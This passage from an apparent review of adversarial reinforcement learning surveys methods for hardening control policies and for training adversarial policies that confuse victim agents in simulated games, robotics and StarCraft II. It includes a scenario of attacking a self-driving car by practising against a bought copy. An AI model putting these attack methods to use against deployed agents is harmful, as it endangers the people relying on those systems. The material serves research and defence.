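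Reddi and colleagues change the adversary instead. They reward it for keeping its behaviour random, with a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. Its ideal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-J(s,a')/\alpha\right),$$

where $J(s,a')$ is the return left to the protagonist after the action $a'$. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 90 and another leaves it with 100. At a temperature of 100, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time. At 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 practically always. Economists call this kind of imperfect choice bounded rationality.

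Training starts at a high temperature, with an adversary that acts almost at random. An automatic schedule then lowers the temperature as long as the protagonist's average return stays above a chosen threshold. By the end, the adversary is close to the fully harmful adversary in the 2017 method.

Reddi and colleagues tested the trained protagonists in two ways on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with forces as the disturbance. They trained a new adversary against each frozen protagonist, and separately changed properties such as mass and friction with no adversary present. The table compares the returns with those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains without an adversary.

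| Method | Against a new adversary | With changed bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin dynamics | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Action adversary of slowly rising strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit on the automatic schedule | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Bounded rationality | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Agents trained against an adversary with the 2017 method were slightly easier to beat than agents trained without one. The disturbances were forces on the robots' bodies, so the choice between forces and altered actions cannot fully explain the weakness found in the swap test. The method did help when the robots' bodies were changed, which fits the original experiments. Reddi and colleagues deliberately used strong forces, and they attribute the poor results to adversaries that disrupted learning.

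The fourth row used the same kind of schedule but raised the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature. In 2019, Gu and colleagues had suggested raising the force limit gradually, but here it gave no benefit on either test. The gain from bounded rationality therefore does not come simply from starting with an easy opponent.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of it. The robot did not learn the task when trained with the 2017 method. When trained using bounded rationality, it learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training.

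### An adversary that learns too quickly

A schedule helps early in training, but an adversary can still outperform the protagonist later. Stackelberg training, named after a market model with a leader and a follower, makes the protagonist the leader, as the double-loop algorithm does for linear systems. With neural networks, each small step by the protagonist would require another long round of adversary training. The scheme also doesn't restrain an adversary that is too strong.

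Zhai and colleagues restrain the adversary with a dissipation inequality, a condition from control theory that limits a disturbance's harm according to the energy it puts in. Reddi and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it requires more knowledge of the system than they assumed. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues derive the worst perturbation mathematically and build it into the calculation of the value function, which avoids training two learners against each other.

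*Taming the Adversary* proposes a simpler restraint, in which the adversary maximises the ratio of the controller's total cost to the total squared force. A larger push helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a greater percentage than the squared force. Doubling the force, for example, helps only if it more than quadruples the cost. The adversary therefore has no reason to push harder than necessary, but it still gains from a push that tips the pendulum over. For a fixed adversary, the controller's updates point in the same direction as before, so the ratio affects the controller only through the disturbances it faces.

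The pendulum has some cost even when nobody pushes it, so an adversary could make a pure ratio arbitrarily large by pushing with almost no force. The algorithm prevents this by adding 1 to each denominator. The method has no formal guarantee, unlike the H-infinity controllers that inspired it.

Its tests cover two simulated pendulums, with 20 seeds for each method. The baselines were ordinary training, domain randomization, random forces, the 2017 method and both action adversaries. These are the average costs on the double pendulum under a constant sideways force.

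| Force in the test | Ratio method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (2017 method) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (2017 method) |

At a force of 4, the double pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with the ratio method and in at least 54% with every other method in the main comparison. The advantage nearly disappeared at a force of 6, which exceeds the training limit of 5. When the masses were changed, the ratio method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, but its average over all nine was not significantly better than that of random forces.

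On the single pendulum, the method did worse than ordinary training both without a disturbance and under the strongest push. The paper attributes this to the task being easier: an unrestrained adversary does little damage, so restraining it helps little. A constant force is also a mild test, because it does not adapt to the controller. These figures do not measure how the method would perform against a newly trained adversary.

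### Disturbances that make the task impossible

An adversary that learns at the right speed can still apply a disturbance that no policy could survive. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the agent can still recover a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its best return under the worst attack and its best return without an attack. If those returns are 20 and 100 from some state and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$ under the attack.

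In a large task, these best returns are unknown, so the method estimates them with a network that predicts the return for each state and attack strength, assuming that a slightly older copy of the agent is in control. It checks 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that meets the requirement. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it.

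The experiments with neural networks used HalfCheetah and three seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training at random strengths gave broader robustness, and the adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher returns than either, both with and without attacks. However, all of these attacks altered the agent's observations. Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the dynamics of such tasks to future work, so the evidence on dynamics adversaries is limited to the small grid world.

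### Unreliable value estimates

Most recent methods improve the policy using a critic's estimates of the return that follows each action. A changing adversary makes those estimates unreliable, because the same action may succeed at one time and fail at another. Standard SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the return. If they predict 100 and 80, it uses 80, which is 10 below their average. The estimate it uses falls further below the average as the two predictions move apart, which makes the agent's behavior more pessimistic.

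Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, train five critics and combine them as

$$Q = \text{mean} + \beta \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

The weight $\beta$ falls from 1 at the start of training to about 0.19 at the end. If the critics average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the agent uses an estimate of 110 at first and about 102 by the end. The early optimism encourages it to try actions whose results are uncertain. Replacing this formula with the usual choice, the lowest of the critics' estimates, did more harm than removing any other part of the method. The paper proves that the combined estimate ends up close to the true value, but the proof assumes that each critic is right on average, which training does not ensure.

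*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026), by several of the same researchers, uses two critics and penalises differences between their estimates. It also makes the adversary attack less strongly when the protagonist is in danger. A risk score $R(s)$ rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops too low, and the adversary's reward becomes $-(r + R(s))$, where $r$ is the protagonist's reward. This lowers the adversary's reward for keeping the robot on the verge of a fall, where the robot would learn little. The game is no longer exactly zero-sum, because the protagonist does not receive $R(s)$.

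Both papers build on the bounded-rationality method, use forces as the disturbance, and train a new adversary against each finished protagonist. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Task | 2017 method | Bounded rationality | Five critics | Risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 | 300 ± 47 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 | 310 ± 27 |
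| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | – |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 | – |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | – | 190 ± 191 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | – | 499 ± 0.3 |

Using five critics greatly improved results on Walker-Run, Hopper-Hop and the sparse cartpole task, which rewards the robot only when the pole is nearly upright. The older methods succeeded in some runs on these tasks and failed in others, while the five critics gave similar results every time. Bounded rationality did no better than the 2017 method on several of these tasks, a weaker result than its own paper's average over 15 tasks.

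The evidence for the risk-sensitive method is weaker. On Hopper-Stand, the reported spread of its results across seeds was as large as their average, and Cartpole-Balance was so easy that it did not separate the method from the older ones in the table. The paper does not compare it with the five critics, which scored higher on Walker-Run and about the same on Cheetah-Run. The size of the uncertainty is also unclear, because the two papers give identical baseline figures but the spread is labelled a standard error in one and a standard deviation in the other. With five seeds, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error. All of these experiments, like the tests of the ratio method and the reward-preserving attacks, took place in simulation.

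## Simulated robots attacked by an ordinary opponent

The hardened robots of the last two sections never faced another player. Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned to run, kick and wrestle by playing each other for hundreds of millions of time steps. New opponents with less than 3% as much training beat many of these robots, in some games without ever standing up, even though the robots had trained against opponents that were trying to beat them.

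### The attacker's powers

The victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The attacker has only black-box access to the victim and can move only its own body. The simulator prevents limbs from passing through each other and limits how far each joint can turn.

At the end of each game, the attacker receives a positive reward if it wins and a negative one if it loses or ties. It receives no separate reward for blocking a shot or behaving like a goalkeeper.

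Gleave and colleagues give examples of how a real attacker might get this kind of access. Someone who wanted to attack a self-driving car could buy the same model, practise against it, and restore its factory settings whenever it adapted. If the target is not for sale, the attacker could train a network to imitate it and practise against the imitation.

### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) created the games, trained the agents and released them in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. Gleave and colleagues used these agents as victims instead of training their own, so that nobody could attribute the results to poor training on their part.

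| Game | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner wins by reaching the finish line. Otherwise the blocker wins. | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker wins by scoring. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, if it has stayed near the goal. | 3 kickers |
| Sumo Humans | A wrestler wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. | 3 wrestlers |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies called ants. | 4 wrestlers |

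Each player observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The kickers' and wrestlers' networks have memory, but the runner's does not.

The victims trained by self-play for between 680 and 1360 million time steps. For the first 10% to 15% of a typical run, they also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and walking, because an untrained humanoid almost never scores a goal by accident. After that, they were rewarded only for the outcome of the game. Bansal and colleagues used older versions of each agent as opponents because training against the latest version alone often left one side too far behind to recover.

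Gleave and colleagues changed one rule of the sumo game. Originally, the match was a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Under the new rule, the wrestler that falls loses, so an attacker can win without contact. The change is fair to the victim because the original game gave both wrestlers −1000 for a tie, the same as for a defeat, so victims already had a reason not to fall over by themselves.

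### Training the attacker

The attacker started with random weights and trained with PPO for 20 million time steps, between 1.5% and 3% as many as the victims. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim, kept the best, and tested it over 1,000 games.

Gleave said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2020) that he had doubted this would work. A policy with random weights rarely beats a competent victim, so it rarely gets the reward it needs to learn. Michael Dennis, a co-author, kept trying until it worked.

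The researchers tried starting from a better player, a normal opponent from the victim's own self-play, but it did not improve with further training against the frozen victim. Self-play had brought that opponent to a point where small changes to its policy no longer helped, although a very different policy could win far more often.

In the asymmetric games, the attacker always played the blocker or the goalkeeper. In early experiments, attackers had done better in these roles than in the opposing ones, and Gleave and colleagues did not retry the opposing roles after improving their method. A goalkeeper wins if the kicker malfunctions, whereas an attacking kicker would have to disable the goalkeeper and then score. The results therefore show little about how easily a goalkeeper or a blocker can be attacked.

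### Results by game

The Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an undated web article, repeats the attack on the same victims. The table compares its win rates with those from the original attack. Each Kick and Defend figure is for a single kicker.

| Game | Normal opponent | Adversarial policy | Adversarial policy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | 71% |
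| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 81% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 1 | – | 87% | 70% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 2 | 71% | 63% | 12% |
| Sumo Humans, victim 3 | – | 44% | 36% |
| Sumo Ants | – | At most 12% | Failed |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker falls down at the start and writhes on the ground. It never touches the runner, but the runner still fails to reach the finish line in 86% of games. The adversarial goalkeeper also lies on the ground, with its limbs contorted, and does not try to stop the ball. The kicker often fails to kick at all, and sometimes falls over.

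A sumo wrestler cannot win this way because it loses as soon as it falls. The adversarial wrestler instead kneels stably in the centre of the ring. Victim 1 usually falls over while trying to tackle it. The other two victims do better, losing less often to the adversarial policy than to normal opponents. Even so, the adversarial wrestler wins 63% of its games against victim 2 without trying to knock it down. In Sumo Ants the attack fails against all four victims.

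The replication confirms the general pattern, but its exact figures are less reliable. For example, the attacker wins 70% of games against the first sumo victim according to the text, while that victim wins 37% according to the table, and these add up to more than 100%.

Robustness to forces may not protect a sumo agent from opponents. Bansal and colleagues had exposed a sumo agent to strong winds that it had never met in training, with the inputs that normally describe the opponent all set to zero. At the weakest force they tried, it stayed up for 372 time steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo agent thus resisted unfamiliar forces well when it had no opponent to observe, but agents trained in the same game fall over in front of an opponent that only kneels.

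### Confused or outplayed?

An attacker with a high win rate may have become a strong blocker, or it may be a poor one that makes this particular runner malfunction. The videos suggest a malfunction, and Gleave and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways.

They first tested whether any unusual opponent would have the same effect. They used one humanoid that moves its joints at random, so it also falls and flails, and another that exerts no force, so it collapses and lies still. Self-play agents rarely meet either after early training. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The runner can therefore generally handle an opponent on the ground, but it fails against particular postures and movements that the attacker had to search for.

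The same test is less informative in the other games. The random and motionless opponents also won less than 1% of sumo games, but a humanoid that acts at random falls within a few steps and loses before the victim has much to respond to. In Kick and Defend, these opponents won 30% to 50% of games without deliberately defending the goal. The kickers miss often, so the adversarial goalkeeper's 93% win rate includes many games the kicker might have lost anyway.

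In the most persuasive test, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim, the runner, to its opponent's position. They kept the runner's network unchanged but replaced the observed position with a constant taken from a typical starting position. These are the runner's win rates in You Shall Not Pass.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
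| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

A runner that cannot see the adversarial blocker wins almost every game. Blinding the runner would not help if the blocker were physically in the way, so the attack must work through what the runner observes. Blinding does not work as a defence, because a runner that cannot see a normal blocker usually does badly.

A feint also works through what the opponent sees. A goalkeeper who dives the wrong way after a feint would have done better with closed eyes, but has been outplayed rather than confused, because the threatened shot was a real possibility that the goalkeeper had to guard against. The blocker on the ground poses no such threat, since a runner that carries on reaches the line 99% of the time. In You Shall Not Pass, the blinding test and the harmlessness of the random opponent together make a strong case that the victim is confused.

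The evidence from the other games is weaker. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in those games, but the Safe RL Team could reproduce the effect only in You Shall Not Pass, where its blinded runner also won 99% of games. In Kick and Defend, the team's second kicker won 33% of games against its attacker when it could see and 2% when blinded.

The team suspects that the two experiments blinded the victim differently. In these games, the victim observes the opponent's position relative to its own. If that number stays constant while the victim moves, the opponent appears to move with the victim, which is itself a strange observation. The team believes that Gleave and colleagues adjusted the number so that the imaginary opponent stayed in one place.

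A later and stronger attack, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, could learn to win by taking advantage of a game's unfairness as well as by confusing its victim.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The results in You Shall Not Pass are non-transitive, so no ranking of the four policies fits them. The adversarial blocker beats the runner that can see, the blinded runner beats the adversarial blocker, the normal blocker beats the blinded runner, and the runner that can see narrowly beats the normal blocker. Rankings are much clearer in human sport, where a professional footballer reliably beats an amateur. Gleave (2020) suggests in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that non-transitivity may explain the vulnerability, because self-play relies on the assumption that an agent which beats its current opponent has become better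 in general.

The two players may also have missed the same tactic during training. If no blocker ever lay contorted on the ground, the runner had no reason to learn how to get past one, and the blocker would not discover the tactic through small changes to a policy that already worked. Gleave told Filan that training against opponents chosen at random from a larger group would probably explore more of the possible policies.

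If only wins count, the released runner and blocker were not at a Nash equilibrium, because the blocker could raise its win rate from 47% to 86% by changing its policy alone. The exploitabilities of the two policies therefore add up to at least 39 percentage points.

However, the original blocker had trained for a slightly different goal. Bansal and colleagues gave it +1000 for stopping the runner if it was standing at the end, 0 if it stopped the runner but had fallen, and −1000 if the runner got through. On that scale, a blocker that wins 86% of its games lying down has an average reward of

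$$0.86 \times 0 - 0.14 \times 1000 = -140.$$

The normal blocker averages $0.47 \times 1000 - 0.53 \times 1000 = -60$ if it is standing at the end of every game it wins. Its average stays above the adversarial blocker's as long as it is standing after at least 39 of every 47 wins. Self-play may therefore have given the blocker no incentive to learn the adversarial policy. The goalkeeper also had an incentive to stay upright, because it received a bonus of 500 for standing at the end of a successful defence and another 500 for touching the ball.

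The runner's weakness is real, since it lost 1000 whether or not the blocker was standing. But the difference in rewards makes the result weaker evidence against self-play itself. Rewarding training opponents for realistic behaviour, as Bansal and colleagues did for the goalkeeper, also narrows the range of behaviour that the protagonist learns to handle.

### The victim's activations

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the feed-forward layers in the victims' networks, 128 numbers at each time step. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to activations from 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent. The model describes where the activations usually lie as a combination of 20 bell-shaped clusters. They then used it to calculate the likelihood of the victims' activations against other opponents.

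The victim's activations were least likely against adversarial policies and slightly more likely against random opponents. Activations against other normal opponents were mostly about as likely as those against the opponent used for fitting, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those against the random opponent. In a two-dimensional map, one kicker's activations were also more scattered against the adversarial goalkeeper than against a random or normal one.

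This fits confusion, but it is weaker evidence than the blinding test. A random blocker also produces unusual activations but almost never stops the runner, so unusual activations alone do not cause the failure. The analysis also does not identify which activations lead to a bad action.

In the interview with Filan, Gleave's best guess was that the victim relies on cues that were useful in training. A kicker might learn to adjust its step to the direction the goalkeeper leans. An adversarial goalkeeper that twists its limbs into an extreme position could then trigger a much larger adjustment than usual and throw the kicker off balance. Nobody had confirmed this mechanism at the time.

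Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent could switch to a more cautious policy when its activations become too unlikely. In Sumo Humans, an agent using this method would have difficulty telling an unfamiliar but normal opponent from a random one.

### Does the attack need many dimensions?

Image classifiers become easier to fool as their inputs grow larger, and Gleave and colleagues expected victims to become easier to fool as they observe more numbers that the opponent controls. The opponent's joint positions account for 24 of the numbers that a victim observes in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. The attack won 44% to 87% of games with humanoids and at most 12% with ants, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

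But the ant and the humanoid also differ in how easily they fall. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it stays up even if it applies a constant effort to its joints. A humanoid must balance all the time, and a slightly wrong movement can make it fall. An attack that works by making the victim fall is therefore much less likely to succeed against an ant, however many numbers the attacker controls.

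The ants may also have had better training. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant acting at random is still a good opponent in a small ring, whereas a random humanoid falls almost immediately. Ants could therefore have learned something useful from their opponents' clumsy early versions. Filan proposed separating these effects by letting an adversarial ant wrestle a humanoid victim. Gleave liked the idea, but Bansal and colleagues had released no policies for such a match.

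*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* describes a cleaner test that keeps the bodies and the task the same. In a game called Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender. The standard attack failed. The researchers then let each player send one symbol from a fixed list to the other player at each step. The symbols had no effect on movement or reward, so the best policy was to ignore them.

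The attack succeeded when the list had 50 or 100 symbols and failed when it had 10. Since nothing else had changed, the extra inputs must have made the victims vulnerable. The attack was strong only when the adversary played the defender, which then received almost twice the return of a normal defender. The aggressor cannot ignore the defender because it needs the defender's movements to find the target, so the defender can use those movements to mislead it.

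Large inputs are not always necessary. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a robot that had to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither could cross, so the human's position had no bearing on the task. The robot observed the exact positions of everything, and the human could change little more than its own two coordinates in that observation.

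They trained five robots alongside a human that took random steps, and all five came close to the maximum return of 6. They then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. When the human loitered near the edge of the map, some robots stopped, often on the way to the second box, and stood still until the episode ended. Average returns fell by as much as 126%, which put them below zero because each step carried a small penalty. Some of the humans also disrupted robots they had never trained against, so an attacker may not need access to its target.

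The cause seems to be poor coverage in training. A human that takes independent random steps tends to stay near its starting point, so the robots had rarely encountered one in the corners. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, which took it over much more of its side of the road. The attack no longer worked, and every robot averaged at least 5.27 against every adversarial human. The new robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so they had not learned to ignore it.

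Coverage also explains why the number of dimensions matters. A training partner can visit most of a small area in a reasonable time, but no partner can show a humanoid every combination of 24 joint positions. An attack can succeed through only two dimensions if training neglects part of their range, and each added dimension makes full coverage harder. The remedy that worked for the box-carrying robot may therefore be impractical for a humanoid, as Lim and Soh acknowledge.

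### Fine-tuning against the attacker

The obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the policy that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass. A runner that trained only against the adversarial blocker learned to beat it but lost its ability to play against a normal one. They therefore trained the runner with half the episodes against each blocker, for 20 million time steps, as long as the attacker had trained.

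The mixed training cut the win rate of the adversarial blocker it included from 86% to 11%. The runner did only slightly worse against the normal blocker than before.

Fine-tuning protected the runner from the first adversarial blocker but not from a new one trained the same way. When they froze the hardened runner and repeated the attack from the beginning, the new blocker won 88% of its games, about as many as the first had won against the original runner.

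The new blocker, however, trips the runner instead of flailing at a distance. It also wins 76% of its games against the original runner, which it had never trained against. Gleave takes the change in tactics as a sign that the hardened runner is meaningfully more robust. That is plausible, since a blocker that has to make contact is closer to playing the game as intended. But the runner still loses as often as before, and one extra round of hardening cannot show whether more rounds would leave no easy attack. Later experiments with Go programs repeated this kind of hardening many times on a much larger scale.

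### Training against a population of opponents

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* tests whether a more varied set of opponents gives broader protection. The protagonist trains against several opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Unlike in the population experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, every opponent receives as much training as the protagonist, so adding opponents does not make each one weaker. With $n$ opponents, the total training is therefore $n + 1$ times that of the protagonist alone.

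In Simple Push with 50 symbols, protagonists trained against two opponents did about as well against a new attacker with equal training as self-play agents did against their usual opponents. An attacker had to train for at least as many time steps as the protagonist to do better than the protagonist's training opponents had done, and even with twice as many it gained only a little. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents were not clearly better than two, perhaps because the game allows only a few basic strategies.

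The other game, Laser Tag, leaves more room for variation. Two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to overtake agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many against a protagonist that had trained with 80 opponents, which took 81 times as much training.

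With more training, attackers overtook the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because their training became unstable, and some self-play agents were hard to beat from the start. The benefit of training with a population therefore depends on how long the attacker can train. The paper argues that it may still be worthwhile if the defender can limit how many games an attacker plays, for example by restricting access to the agent through an online service.

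## Attackers with more knowledge, other goals or another role in the game

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers that saw only how the victim behaved, played as its opponent, and gained exactly what it lost. Later researchers relaxed these conditions, mostly one at a time. Attackers that knew more about the victim usually won more often and needed less training.

### Finding the victim's most sensitive inputs

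An attacker that learns only from wins and losses gets no hint about which of its movements upset the victim. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a more direct signal. Their attacker earns extra reward when a small change in what the victim observes leads to a large change in what it does:

$$\lVert \hat{a}_v - a_v \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{o}_v - o_v \rVert_1.$$

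Here $o_v$ and $a_v$ are the victim's next observation and action in recorded play. The hats mark predictions of what they would have been if the attacker had followed its updated policy.

To make these predictions, the attacker trains two networks on recorded games. One predicts the victim's next observation, and the other imitates the victim's actions. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need to know what the victim observes, which black-box access as defined earlier doesn't include.

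The extra reward is useful only when the attacker can influence the victim. Wu and colleagues therefore keep only the attacker's part of the victim's observation, scaled by its influence on the action, and recompute the imitation's action from this input alone. If the action changes by an amount $I$, the extra reward gets the weight $1/(1+I)$. This weight is largest when the attacker's behaviour mostly determines what the victim does.

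In You Shall Not Pass, this attacker won about 60% of its games, against about 50% for the original method. Both figures are averages over eight training runs, whereas the original 86% came from the best of five. In Pong, the new attacker averaged 100% and the original method 90%. The improvement depended on the weighting. With a constant weight, the attacker did no better than the original, and with random importance scores it won only about 40% of its games.

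### Reading or imitating the victim

Wu and colleagues also replaced the imitation with the victim's real network, and the win rate hardly changed, so a good imitation was enough for calculating which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues gained much more from white-box access because they fed the victim's internal numbers to the attacker at every step.

The experiments used Google Research Football, in which each player controls a team of eleven, and 20 victims trained for 50 million time steps each. A black-box attacker observed only the field. Three white-box attackers also received information from inside the victim: one received its action probabilities and its estimate of its own future reward, another received the activations of its last layer, and the third received all of these. The reward estimate is useful because what is good for the victim is roughly as bad for the attacker. After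 50 million steps of training, all three white-box attackers scored significantly better than the black-box one. The two that received activations had matched the black-box attacker's final result after only 5 million steps.

The victim computes its activations from a game state that the attacker also sees, so in principle a perfect black-box attacker would not need access to them. The black-box attacker must therefore still have been far from the best response after training for as long as the victims had.

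An attacker without such access can try to learn how the victim behaves by watching it play. In *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022), an imitator trains alongside the attacker and gives it forecasts of the victim's actions, including in situations they have not yet played. A third network learns to distinguish the imitator's games from the victim's, while the imitator learns to produce games that this network classifies as the victim's. The imitator is also rewarded when the attacker does badly, so the attacker trains against a somewhat stronger version of its victim.

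The imitator has a moving target, because the situations in which it can observe the victim change whenever the attacker's policy changes. Bui and colleagues prove that the change in the victim's expected return is at most

$$\frac{\gamma H \sqrt{2 \ln 2}}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \sqrt{D(s)},$$

where $H$ is the largest size of the victim's value in any state and $D(s)$ measures how far the attacker's old and new policies differ in state $s$. The target therefore settles down once the attacker does. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of the maximum is about $117H$, so the bound is informative only when the attacker's policy barely changes. In the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the method achieved more wins and ties than earlier attacks.

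### Games that are not quite zero-sum

Many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum. A draw may penalise both players equally, and players may earn small rewards during play, such as for gathering resources in the strategy game StarCraft II. An attacker that maximises its own reward can therefore do well without hurting the victim. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* trains the attacker to maximise the difference between its own return and the victim's, which requires knowing the victim's reward at each step. In a zero-sum game, this difference is twice the attacker's return, so maximising it is equivalent to maximising the attacker's return alone.

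In StarCraft II, the new attacker won 98% of its games, compared with 31% for the original method. The table gives the percentage of games that the victim won or tied against each attacker, with and without information about its opponent.

| Game | Original attack, victim sees | Original attack, victim blinded | New attack, victim sees | New attack, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
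| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

Blinding the victim restores its performance in the first two games, so the stronger attack still works there by confusing it. In StarCraft II, the blinded victim loses most of its games, which suggests that the new attacker is also better at the game itself.

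In Sumo Ants, the attacker rarely won but avoided defeat in about 88% of games by jumping out of the ring at the start. This version of the game kept the original rule that a fall without contact is a draw. If the reward is 1000 for a win and $-1000$ for a loss or a draw, an attacker that counts only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat. An attacker that maximizes its own reward minus the victim's gets $-2000$ for a defeat and 0 for a draw, so it learns to jump. This strategy exploits a flaw in the rules, so the result reveals almost nothing about the victim.

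### Self-sabotage in cooperative games

The problem is much worse when the players share a reward. A cook who wants a colleague to fail can refuse to cook, and no colleague could do well with that partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with a small game like this one, in which both players receive the number shown.

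| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then gets $-1$ whatever it does, so it learns nothing from the attack.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy that the victim's side could play. This rules out E, which is never a best reply. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary now chooses D, which is a best reply to B. The victim can mix A and B equally to guarantee itself 0.5 against any rational adversary. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also the attacker's best reply to that victim.

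A learning algorithm cannot easily check this condition. *Rational policy gradient* enforces it with an extra network called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to earn as much reward as possible, mostly with the manipulator as its partner in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator learns to play in ways that give the adversary habits that will fail with the victim, using a calculation of how its own behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step. The adversary also plays a little with the real victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar.

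Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a cramped kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise. The adversary moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other, although moving anticlockwise works equally well if both cooks do it. Better training can avoid such failures. When a related version of the method trained two agents to be as incompatible as possible, they still scored 240 together.

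The researchers also tested hardened agents in a game where two players each collect red or green coins without seeing each other and score when their colours match. The regret attack in the table searches for a partner that another agent does well with but the victim does not.

| Victim's training | Score in training | Ordinary adversary | Rational adversary | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
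| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary, using regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins, so we cannot learn anything about the victims from its perfect record. The rational adversary found almost no weakness in the self-play agent, although the regret attack revealed a serious one. Hardening with regret gave the best protection and only slightly reduced the score in training.

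### Bystanders and traitors

An attacker can be a bystander rather than the victim's opponent or partner. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task, while all other agents kept their policies fixed. The simulated human that disrupted Lim and Soh's box-carrying robot was also a bystander.

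A bystander usually can't see the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues reward the bystander for signs of failure it can recognise, such as damage to the victim or delay in the victim's task. Since the bystander sees only part of the map, they use a network with memory to estimate how much each step contributed to the total reward over the whole game.

In StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in opponent, victims that had won at least 95% of their games won between 0% and 10% when neutral units interfered. With eight soldiers on each side, training took 2 million games using the estimated rewards, compared with 18 million using the reward from earlier attacks. Larger groups of neutral units did more harm. The attack also worked in two driving simulations.

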